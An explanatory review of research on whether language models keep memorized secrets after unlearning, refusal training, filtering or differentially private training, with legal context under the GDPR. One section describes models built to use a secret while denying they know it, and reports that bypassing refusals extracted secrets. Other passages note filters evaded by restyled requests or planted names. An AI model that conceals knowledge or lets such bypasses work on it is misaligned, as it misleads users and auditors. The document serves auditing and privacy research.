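Rupa and Andy ran the test on a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorized nothing and so should show no gap. Its mean gap was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts, so more than half of the average gap appears without any training. The evidence for memorization comes from the later layers, where the two networks differ most. The untrained network's gap peaks in the first layer and disappears by the last, while the trained model's gap peaks at 0.643 in the fourth layer and is still 0.241 in the last.

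The choice of controls may explain part of the probe's remaining accuracy. Both controls for the MIT License deny what the original grants, so comparing them with each other would not show whether the probe had learned to tell granting from denying. The researchers also built 12 memorized and control continuations that shared an opening and used similar tokens. With these, accuracy on new texts was only 0.590 to 0.727.

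A larger test used 30 texts from the Pile, the public dataset on which Pythia was trained. The researchers chose the documents that the model reproduced best, with 98.0% of tokens correct, and took their controls from those it reproduced worst. The gap peaked at 0.413. This is better evidence because the controls were real training data, not text written for the test. However, a model can reproduce predictable text well without having memorized it, and 28 of the 30 texts came from the code-sharing site GitHub.

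A real signal of memorization need not contain the memorized words. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the activations at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, which cut the gap there from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the texts almost as well as before, so it evidently didn't need that direction to produce them. The probe detects that a text is memorized, but nobody could use it to read out an unknown password.

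### Probes after unlearning

Rupa and Andy first tested unlearning on a tiny network with about 810,000 weights, which they had trained to recite one secret sentence. They applied five published methods, including gradient ascent, RMU and training on "I don't know". Four of them cut the probability of the secret from 1 to about one in 8,000 or less, but gradient ascent failed to suppress it. The probe's score stayed at 1.000 after all five methods.

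That result is weaker than it looks because the network held only one secret. The probe had only one memorized text to learn from, so it could succeed by recognizing that text's tokens. The researchers acknowledge the same problem in a similar test, in which they trained eight networks on one secret each, and call the probe "saturated by construction".

The best evidence in the paper comes from a second network, which held nine secrets. The researchers trained it to imitate a "clean" network that had seen the same openings but never a fixed continuation. After this training, its chance of reciting a secret fell from 98% to about 0.003%, close to the clean network's own rate. Yet a probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the clean network. The clean network is the right baseline, and the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a bilingual model trained to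 imitate an English-only one kept traces of Korean.

A high probe score is hard to interpret without a baseline from a model that never saw the forgotten data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that, after one unlearning method, a linear probe on an image classifier could still identify 46.0% of images from the forgotten category. But the result was similar for a classifier retrained without that category, so the score was not a sign that anything had survived unlearning.

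The researchers measured Pythia-70M's recall in nats, a logarithmic unit in which a fall of one nat divides a probability by e, or about 2.72. Training on "I don't know" lowered recall by 1.05 nats per token, which makes a memorized ten-token phrase about 36,000 times less likely. The table also shows how much capability each method preserved, measured by how well the model still predicted other text.

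| Method | Fall in recall, nats per token | Capability kept | Probe at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| Negative preference optimization | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| "I don't know" training | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |
| Rupa and Andy's method | 3.25 | 88.6% | 1.000 |

Recall fell by widely different amounts while the scores in the probe column hardly changed, which suggests suppression, but the test is very small. The scores match 12, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 14, the number of texts in seven pairs, so each score differs from the next by only one text.

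Rupa and Andy also shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the best score across the last five layers each time. The 95th percentile of those scores was 0.929, the same as the probe's score on the original model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the table uses only one layer, and chance scores for one layer would be lower than for the best of five. Still, the original model could certainly recite these texts, so a test that barely separates it from chance is a poor way to find out what unlearning removed.

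### Relearning and planted secrets

Rupa and Andy also retrained the small network on the secret itself to try to bring it back. The secret returned after one step when they had made their main edit, and within three steps when they had edited other parts of the network. The unedited network took two steps. They conclude that the edits had never removed the secret, but the retraining data contained the answer, and they don't report how many steps a network that had never learned the secret would take.

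Their other test avoids this problem by retraining on background text without the secret. Over 50 steps, the edited network's chance of producing the secret stayed below 0.26%, and an untrained network's stayed below 1.6%. This retraining therefore did not revive the secret, unlike the training on trivia questions that brought back Enron addresses.

The probe is even less informative about planted secrets. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite a new string, then applied the probe, which they had fitted to naturally memorized texts. It scored about 0.500, no better than guessing. Fitting a new probe to five planted secrets did not help. The same method would probably have revealed little about the CanaryBench models that never leaked their codes.

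### When a probe points the wrong way

Rupa and Andy's own unlearning method trains the model until memorized texts and controls give the same reading along the probe's direction. When they fitted a new probe to the last layer of the treated Pythia-70M, its accuracy was 0.000. This score doesn't prove erasure, because a probe with no signal to detect would be right about half the time, and reversing the answers of a probe that is always wrong makes it perfectly accurate.

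The researchers therefore report whichever is larger, the accuracy a or 1 − a, so an accuracy of 0.000 becomes 1.000. In a separate test of GPT-2 Medium, this correction changed 0.061 to 0.939. The correction also raises the score expected by chance, to an average of 0.656 for a useless probe tested on seven texts.

The test itself could partly cause the reversal. Suppose training has made the differences between seven memorized texts and their controls add up to zero. If one difference is +6, the other six must add up to −6, so a probe fitted to those six will predict the wrong sign for the seventh. The reversed score would reflect how the training method balanced these particular texts, and reversing the probe might not help with a memorized text from outside the set. Either way, accuracy far below 0.5 does not show that the information is gone.

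### What a failed probe can miss

A linear probe can detect only linear patterns in the activations it is given. Rupa and Andy trained their method against probes on the last token's activations. When they instead averaged the activations over all tokens, a new linear probe scored up to 0.955 on the same model.

Knowledge can remain in a model's weights in a form that linear probes cannot detect, as happened with RMU, which scrambles activations for the material it targets. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RMU did well when its developers checked it with linear probes. Yet when Deeb and Roger retrained on other facts, they recovered most of what RMU had hidden.

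### Deleted facts in the earlier layers

Other methods are designed to read the hidden content itself. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested facts with one-token answers that the open model GPT-J answered correctly. They deleted one fact at a time with ROME, which edits the weights of a single layer. The standard version made the model answer "dummy" instead of the fact.

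A model normally converts activations into token probabilities only after the last layer. The researchers applied the same conversion to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. If the deleted answer was "Spain", it might become the most probable token in the middle layers and then become less probable before the last layer. For each fact, they collected up to 20 candidates, either the most probable tokens at several layers or the tokens whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. An attack succeeded if the deleted answer was among the candidates. For comparison, they reworded the question and sampled the edited model's ordinary answers.

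| Aim of the edit | Top tokens in earlier layers | Largest changes between layers | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the true answer unlikely | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Make tokens equally likely at several layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Reading the changes between layers still succeeded 18% of the time with only one guess per fact. With a different editing method and set of questions, the "dummy" edit left 89% of the deleted answers among 20 candidates.

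The last row is the most useful for judging internal tests. That edit almost cleared the answers from the examined layers, but the model still gave more than a quarter of them when the question changed. An auditor who relied on the logit lens would have passed a model that could still reveal the facts in conversation.

Patil and colleagues did not run the attack on a model that had not been trained on the facts. If a question asks for a country, 20 likely tokens may include the right one by luck, so some of the 38% could be lucky guesses. A random six-digit code would be a much better test, because 20 guesses would include the right code by luck only once in 50,000 attempts. But a code usually spans several tokens, and these experiments covered only single-token answers.

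Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a model's activations can contain information its outputs never show. The final conversion gives every token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If some direction in the activations raises every score equally, information stored along it has no effect on the next token. Under the assumptions of their theorem,

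I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ).

The left side measures how much the next token, Z, reveals about the sensitive fact, S, to someone who already knows the preceding text, C. On the right, ε measures how unevenly the direction changes the scores, and μ is the average position along that direction for a given S. When ε is zero, the token reveals nothing more about S, no matter how much information about S the activations contain. The proof shows that information can be hidden this way, but not that unlearning methods cause it to be hidden.

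To look for such traces in practice, the researchers trained a separate converter for each layer on 80% of the questions a model was meant to forget and tested it on the other 20%. For example, when asked in what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party, a model treated with negative preference optimization answered 2004, but the converter at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the converters generally recovered more than the models' own answers revealed, and leakage from models treated with RMU was substantial.

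These converters are much more powerful than a linear probe with two possible answers, so they can also learn more themselves. The study has no baseline from models that never saw the material. The missing baseline matters for the TOFU benchmark, where Feng and colleagues found that training on some questions about the invented authors helped with others.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to resist their own converters, which made relearning somewhat harder. After retraining on part of the forgotten news articles, a model trained this way scored 26.8 for reproducing them, compared with 41.3 for the comparison method. That is a 35% reduction, though the paper reports it as 61%.

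### Models that know a secret and deny it

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One type gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal what the instruction says. A third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but claims not to know the user's gender.

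The auditor, a smaller language model, tried to guess each secret. As a baseline, it saw only the prompt and the tested model's reply. In other trials it also received information from the tested model's activations, such as the tokens they most resembled or descriptions of the active features. As a negative control, the researchers took the same information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. The table uses the best internal method for each type of secret. The figures for the instruction are similarity scores out of 100, and the others are percentages of correct guesses.

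| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request: text only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary request: text and activations | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Ordinary request: text and the original model's activations | 29.9 | 27.4 | 50.0 |
| Request for the secret: text only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Request for the secret: text and activations | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
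| Request for the secret: refusal bypassed | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

In the control, activations from the original model were little or no help, which is convincing evidence that the auditor was learning something specific to the trained models. But bypassing the refusal worked better than reading the activations for all three secrets.

When the model gave hints about the secret word, it had to use the word internally, and its activations often revealed it. When someone asked for the word directly, the model could refuse without using it, and the internal tests nearly always failed, even though the knowledge was in the weights both times. An auditor who examines activations only during refusals may therefore find nothing, however well the model has memorized the secret.

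How researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to read. In an earlier version of the study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations toward the secret, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good. The hidden instruction is less relevant to memorization than the other secrets, because it is in the prompt and the model only has to decode it.

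In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. On direct requests for the secret word, their method was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

They also tested whether oracles could recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that were not in the prompt. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favorite food. The oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. An open model used as the reader without the special training answered about 5% correctly. The fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended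 questions correctly, so the oracles missed most of the facts the open models had learned. The oracles also often gave wrong answers without indicating uncertainty.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on models that keep secrets can develop blind spots for the concept a model is hiding. A failed reading may therefore reflect a fault in the oracle.

### Facts that developers trained models to withhold

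All these secrets and deletions were artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied facts that developers had trained commercial models to hide. Several Chinese models refuse or give false answers to questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions and chose 90 for the test from those a Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They compiled more than 1,500 associated facts and collected ten answers to each question.

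One Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the censored facts before fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and 73% afterward. The training examples included none of these facts, so the model must already have contained them. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also made the models' answers more truthful, which suggests that fine-tuning can weaken this kind of suppression unintentionally.

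The activations contained evidence of the hidden knowledge too. The researchers fitted linear probes to the model's activations as it processed simple, unrelated statements under instructions to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probes could detect many of the false answers on censored subjects. On the same Qwen3 model, they did nearly as well as the model itself did when asked to judge its own answers.

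This is good evidence that a developer's training can suppress real knowledge without removing it. But the censored facts concern events that many documents describe, and the researchers chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. A password that appeared on one web page would probably leave a much fainter trace, and no probe in these studies has detected such a trace.

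## Filters, data removal and differentially private training

Refusal training is meant to hide a secret that a model may already have memorized. A developer can also intervene earlier, by changing the training data or the training procedure, or later, by filtering the model's replies before they reach users. These protections differ in what they guarantee and in whether they still work against someone who has the model's weights.

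| Protection | What it guarantees | Works against someone with the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | nothing definite | no | some refusals of harmless requests |
| Output filter | a listed string never leaves the service | no | a stored list, some blocked harmless text |
| Training without the record | the weights don't depend on the record | yes | finding every copy, and a new training run if the model already exists |
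| Differentially private training | a limit on the effect of any one record | yes | more computing and a less capable model |

### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's text before the user sees it. The simplest kind uses exact matching, blocking any reply that contains a string from a stored list. It doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so even if fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, the filter still blocks the listed strings as long as every reply passes through it.

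A filter that rejects whole replies may leave the user without an answer, because a model that has memorized a passage well will produce it again on every retry. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, designed a filter that works token by token. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the last ten tokens, including the new one, would match a listed sequence from the training data. If so, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. This made the output of four open models less similar to their training data without reducing their performance on other tasks.

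The list has to be small enough to search at every step. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. A table of every ten-token sequence in 800 gigabytes of training text took up 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out sequences that occurred only once helped reduce it to 1.6 gigabytes, but a password from a single web page would then be missing.

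Filters can also miss short secrets. A six-digit code takes up at most six tokens, so a ten-token filter would miss it if the model repeated it in a new sentence. The developer could list the code itself, but would first have to know it, and the filter would also block harmless replies that happened to contain the same number. The list would need protecting too, and even storing it as a Bloom filter would give little protection, since anyone who obtained the Bloom filter could check all million possible codes against it.

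Exact matching also lets near-copies through. With the filter on, the models sometimes continued a memorized text with changed spelling, punctuation or spacing, or with "&" in place of "and". Many of the closest copies the filter missed were lists of numbers. Without the filter, measured memorization as much as doubled when near-copies were counted along with exact ones, although Ippolito and colleagues warn that their similarity score can overcount or undercount near-copies. They also found that users could bypass the filter in GitHub's code assistant, Copilot, by changing the style of a request.

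A filter could also recognize common variants, such as a code written with added spaces or in base64, but no developer can list every possible one.

Google's Gemini has a filter for copied text. Google Cloud's *vertexai.preview.generative_models.FinishReason* lists "RECITATION" among the reasons a reply can stop and defines it as a flag for "unauthorized citations". In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply accompanied by this code, a book's title, and start and end positions. They infer that Google keeps copies of the books in the system that runs the model. The filter must have a stored record of the text, but it could be an index of coded fingerprints rather than readable books.

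The filter lowered some of Gemini's scores but did not stop the copying. *Sapiens* was one of the books that triggered the filter, yet after fine-tuning, matches of 50 words or more still covered 41.6% of the book. Liu and colleagues don't explain why these passages got through. When the filter correctly stops a recited passage, that is also evidence that the model could produce the text. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, likewise describe such filters as masking memorization without removing it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

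### Scrubbing, deduplication and retraining

Scrubbing means searching the training data for secrets and deleting or replacing them before training. A simple pattern can find most phone numbers, but other private details have no fixed form. In *Just Fine-tune Twice*, Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022) compared four detectors on two sentences from a conversation about a divorce. The detectors that look for names, dates and similar items replaced "Alice" in "Did you hear Alice is getting divorced?" But they left "What are you going to do about the custody of the kids?" unchanged, because no single word in it identifies anyone. The strictest detector also removed verbs, subjects and objects, which protected both sentences but left little for a model to learn from.

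Incomplete scrubbing can even make memorization worse, as it did when Schwarzschild and colleagues redacted codes in the input but not in the response.

Deduplication keeps one copy of repeated text and removes the rest. It should help considerably, since the Hubble models barely memorized biographies that appeared once. But Ippolito and colleagues point out that a model may still memorize the remaining copy. Deduplication can also miss a phone number that appears on several pages if the surrounding text differs.

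If a model has already trained on a secret, the most reliable remedy is to delete every copy from the data, including any outputs of the old model that reveal it, and train again from random weights. If the secret is a random code, the new weights can't depend on it because it played no part in producing them. The new model therefore meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, and no test of its behavior is needed to show this. Researchers compare unlearning methods with retraining for this reason.

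Borkar and colleagues note that, because of the cost, developers may process deletion requests in batches, so a secret could remain in the deployed model until the next training run.

### How one person's data affects another's risk

Retraining a model without someone's record protects that person, but it can expose other people's records. Borkar and colleagues tested this with the same model and Enron addresses as before. They collected the addresses that the fine-tuned model produced, deleted them from the data and fine-tuned the original model again on what remained. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the same prompts produced others. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

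To allow for chance differences between training runs, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, more new addresses could be extracted from the models retrained after a deletion than from those trained without one. The original model had already assigned these new addresses unusually high probabilities, similar to those of the addresses extracted first. They were probably already close to being extractable, but this doesn't explain why deleting other addresses made them so.

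Adding data had a larger effect. The researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the same pool of addresses, from 10% to 100%. The model trained on half of the pool revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of it revealed 283, about five times as many. Addresses that were in the data from the start also became easier to extract, by a factor of about 7.5 in the most extreme case.

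These experiments fine-tuned an older model and tested only one kind of personal detail, email addresses. Email addresses share first names and company domains, so they may affect one another more than random codes would. Still, a developer who retrains after a deletion request should retest the remaining records for extraction, not just the deleted ones.

### Differential privacy

Scrubbing fails when a detector misses a secret. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting the effect of every record, whether or not anyone knows that it is sensitive. Shi and colleagues give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. For every set of possible results T,

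P(M(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ T) + δ.

Here the result is a trained model, and T could be the set of models from which a particular attacker would recover a code. The inequality limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model when the code's record is in the data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. The limit holds whatever the attacker does with the weights, including further training and probes.

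If ε and δ were both zero, the record would have no effect on the model, which is removal in Deeb and Roger's sense. But no other record would have any effect either, so the model could learn nothing from its data. Useful private training therefore limits what a model can reveal about each record without reducing it to zero.

The usual method changes each training step in two ways. Normally, the developer calculates a gradient for each example, which is the direction and size of the change to the weights that would make the example more probable, and averages the gradients. Private training first clips them, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds random noise:

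update = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC · z]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, B is the number of examples in the step, σ sets the amount of noise and z is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. If C is 1, clipping multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 0.2. Clipping stops one surprising example, such as a random password, from having an outsized effect, and the noise helps hide the effect that remains. The developer then calculates ε and δ for all the training steps together.

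Suppose a six-digit code occurs in one record, and an attacker who has the model gets one guess. Without that record, the chance of success is one in a million. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the chance with the record is at most

e² × 0.000001 + 0.00000000011 ≈ 0.0000074,

or 7.4 in a million. With 1,000 guesses, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.74%.

The guarantee is much weaker for secrets that are easy to guess, so differential privacy can rule out extraction only if the secret is hard enough to guess in the first place. Suppose an attacker could guess an email address 20% of the time, and fail 80% of the time, if the record were left out of the training data. The definition also applies with D and D′ exchanged, so when the record is included, the attacker must still fail at least 0.8/e², or about 11%, of the time, and could succeed up to 89% of the time. Che and colleagues prove limits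 of this kind for attackers who can send any number of prompts, and show that no better general limit is possible for many starting probabilities.

### VaultGemma and repeated secrets

Google used this method throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the values used in the example above, ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together.

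It also used some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence as a separate unit. A code from a single web page could therefore occur in seven protected units. Applying the definition once for each copy gives the limit for several copies. Che and colleagues note that this is more precise than multiplying ε by the number of copies. The table continues the example of one guess at a six-digit code.

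| Sequences containing the code | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00074% |
| 2 | 0.0055% |
| 4 | 0.30% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 | 89% |

These are worst-case limits, not estimates of how often VaultGemma would leak a code. They rise quickly as more sequences contain the code, because clipping limits each sequence separately while the amount of noise stays the same. A thousand sequences with the same code can move the weights as much as a thousand times as far as one sequence can.

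Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it essentially does not know a fact that occurs in one sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when developers can tell which data belong to whom. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning with a guarantee that covers one prompt, so it likewise weakens for a person who contributes several.

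In practice, private training can prevent a model from learning repeated facts far better than the worst case suggests. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model, on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. When ε was 13 or less, it did not learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The experiment was small, however. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences in each step, so noise would interfere less with its learning of repeated text.

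Google also tested VaultGemma for memorization. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original text. It found no exact matches and no near-matches (within 10% of the original), whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had some. VaultGemma is a base model, so refusals can't explain this result.

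Finding nothing in a million samples doesn't rule out rare cases. If the samples were random, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so that rate would mean about 38,000 sequences.

The mathematical guarantee is therefore stronger evidence than the test, if Google implemented the method correctly. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used, warns that ordinary training libraries make correct implementation and auditing difficult. Tests can't replace the guarantee, because a dishonest developer could hide memorized text from them. Che and colleagues built a model that passed standard audits and still reproduced a planted text word for word.

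### The loss of capability

Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
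| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The largest relative loss in the table is in recalling facts, the ability closest to recalling secrets. Private training has no means of separating useful rare facts from rare passwords, so it limits the recall of both.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar loss when models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific subjects. A program judged 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma had probably seen these articles in training, while GPT-2 predates them. In other models that they fine-tuned with differential privacy, the noise spread probability over more possible next tokens, which may lead a model to state a fact wrongly instead of leaving it out.

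Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because no model in the comparison differs from VaultGemma only in privacy. Gemma 3 also has a newer training method. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma and scored 50.3% on the science articles, but it has about twice as many weights.

Private training also needs more computing. Using more examples in each training step, called a larger batch, reduces the noise relative to what the examples have in common. Sinha and McKenna found that a developer with a fixed computing budget should therefore train a much smaller model than usual, with much larger batches.

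### Private fine-tuning in 2026

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model with private pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example in September 2026. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion weights, on thousands of machines. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a way for businesses to privately fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes computer code.

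Differentially private training reduces accuracy less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, but the loss can cancel the benefit of fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI systems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differentially private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter no better than before fine-tuning.

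Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by protecting only the sensitive words. They fine-tuned a model normally on scrubbed text, then with differentially private training on the original text. The model could learn ordinary language without noise, but the full guarantee again required a detector that found every secret. For secrets the detector missed, they proposed adding a little noise in the first stage too, which gave only an estimated level of protection.

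Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the process doesn't erase what the model memorized in pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately and ordinarily fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in accuracy on articles from pretraining. That is good for a model's general knowledge, but it gives no reason to expect private fine-tuning to remove a password memorized in pretraining.

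## Developers' privacy claims and the legal tests they face

A developer that trains a model with differential privacy can state its privacy guarantee exactly. Most developers don't train that way, and their claims about private data are less precise. They mostly claim one of four things: the model refuses to reveal the data, the model stores no copies of it, the developer has deleted it, or testing found no leaks. A developer can make all four claims about a model whose weights still hold secrets. Whether it then has a legal problem depends on whether the legal test applies to the model's outputs, its weights or its training data.

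### Refusals and missing copies

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data might include personal information from public sources. The protections it listed included training the model to reject requests that could violate someone's privacy, removing personal information from the training data where feasible, and monitoring what users asked for. Refusals would be useful even if this removal had been complete, because GPT-4 could also infer personal details. For example, it could link a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code. OpenAI did not claim that it had removed all personal information from the data, or that refusal training removed the rest from the model.

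Anthropic says in its privacy center that it trains Claude not to disclose or repeat personal data that happened to be in its training data, even if a user asks. This promise concerns Claude's behavior and implies that Claude may have personal data to repeat. OpenAI says on its help pages that it tries to train its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information about people.

OpenAI and Google went further in written comments to the US Copyright Office in October 2023. OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google wrote that the model contains no copy of the training data. By then, OpenAI had known for two months that Nasr and colleagues had extracted training data from ChatGPT.

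These statements are true only in a narrow sense. Anthropic is right that its models don't store text like a database, but weights can still hold long passages, as the books extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. The Copyright Office addressed this point in a May 2025 report. According to *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), the report cited Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann, who argue that models learn patterns ranging from very abstract to very specific. A pattern that is specific enough is the memorized text itself.

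### Deletion and clean test results

Developers' promises to delete data usually cover stored chats and future training, but not models they have already trained. Anthropic was unusually clear about this when it began training on consumers' chats in 2025, telling users that they could opt out at any time but that their earlier chats would stay in training runs already under way and in finished models. Google tells users of its Gemini app that it keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

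OpenAI has a form for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out their personal information. It has warned in its privacy policy that it may not be able to correct every false statement about a person, and has offered to remove the information from ChatGPT's output instead. Meta acknowledges on its privacy pages that public web text may include names and contact details. It accepts requests from people who have found their details in its AI's replies.

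Offers to keep personal information out of a model's output are useful, because someone whose phone number a chatbot keeps giving to strangers mostly wants it to stop. But this only suppresses the information, which can remain in the model. It also works only while the company runs the model itself, so Meta can't do it for copies of Llama that other people have downloaded.

Google makes the claim about testing in its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It ran a completion test, searched the matching continuations for personal information with an automated detector, and found none. This is useful evidence, but the detector could find personal information only in text the completion test had extracted, and a test of this kind had missed most of the known memorized passages in ChatGPT.

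### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. It also stopped at a few other names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the Australian mayor Brian Hood, and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and the company soon lifted that block.

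Some of the names had an obvious explanation. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery case he had helped expose. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley. Scorza had asked OpenAI to stop processing his data.

Ars Technica reported that the block did not affect people who used OpenAI's models through its developer interface. The filter was therefore part of the chat product, and the models could still write the names. The case shows that a company may filter a chatbot's output when someone objects and it has no practical way to change the model's weights. It doesn't show that the models had memorized anything private about these people, since a name is not a secret and much of what ChatGPT had written about Hood and Turley was false.

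The block also prevented anyone from using ChatGPT to discuss any of the many people called David Mayer, and it let anyone stop ChatGPT partway through summarizing a web page by putting a blocked name on the page. In an April 2024 complaint, the Austrian privacy group noyb described a similar problem. A public figure had asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could block the date only by blocking everything else ChatGPT said about the person.

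### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. A developer therefore benefits greatly if its trained model counts as anonymous, because it then needs no legal basis under the GDPR to run the model, and nobody can demand that it erase their data from the model.

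In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, whether every trained model is anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It said that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never meant the model to produce it, and that regulators have to assess each model separately.

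Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if somebody is very unlikely to obtain personal data about people in the training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used, so a low average is not enough if one person's phone number is easy to obtain.

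The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", a term from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. As the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) summarizes that case law, a risk is insignificant if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so is impossible in practice, for instance because it would take disproportionate time, money and labor.

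Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on the training data and method, who can reach the model, what else those people know or could find out, and what technology is available and how it is developing. The EDPB also tells regulators to consider people the developer didn't intend to have access, which would include someone who stole the weights.

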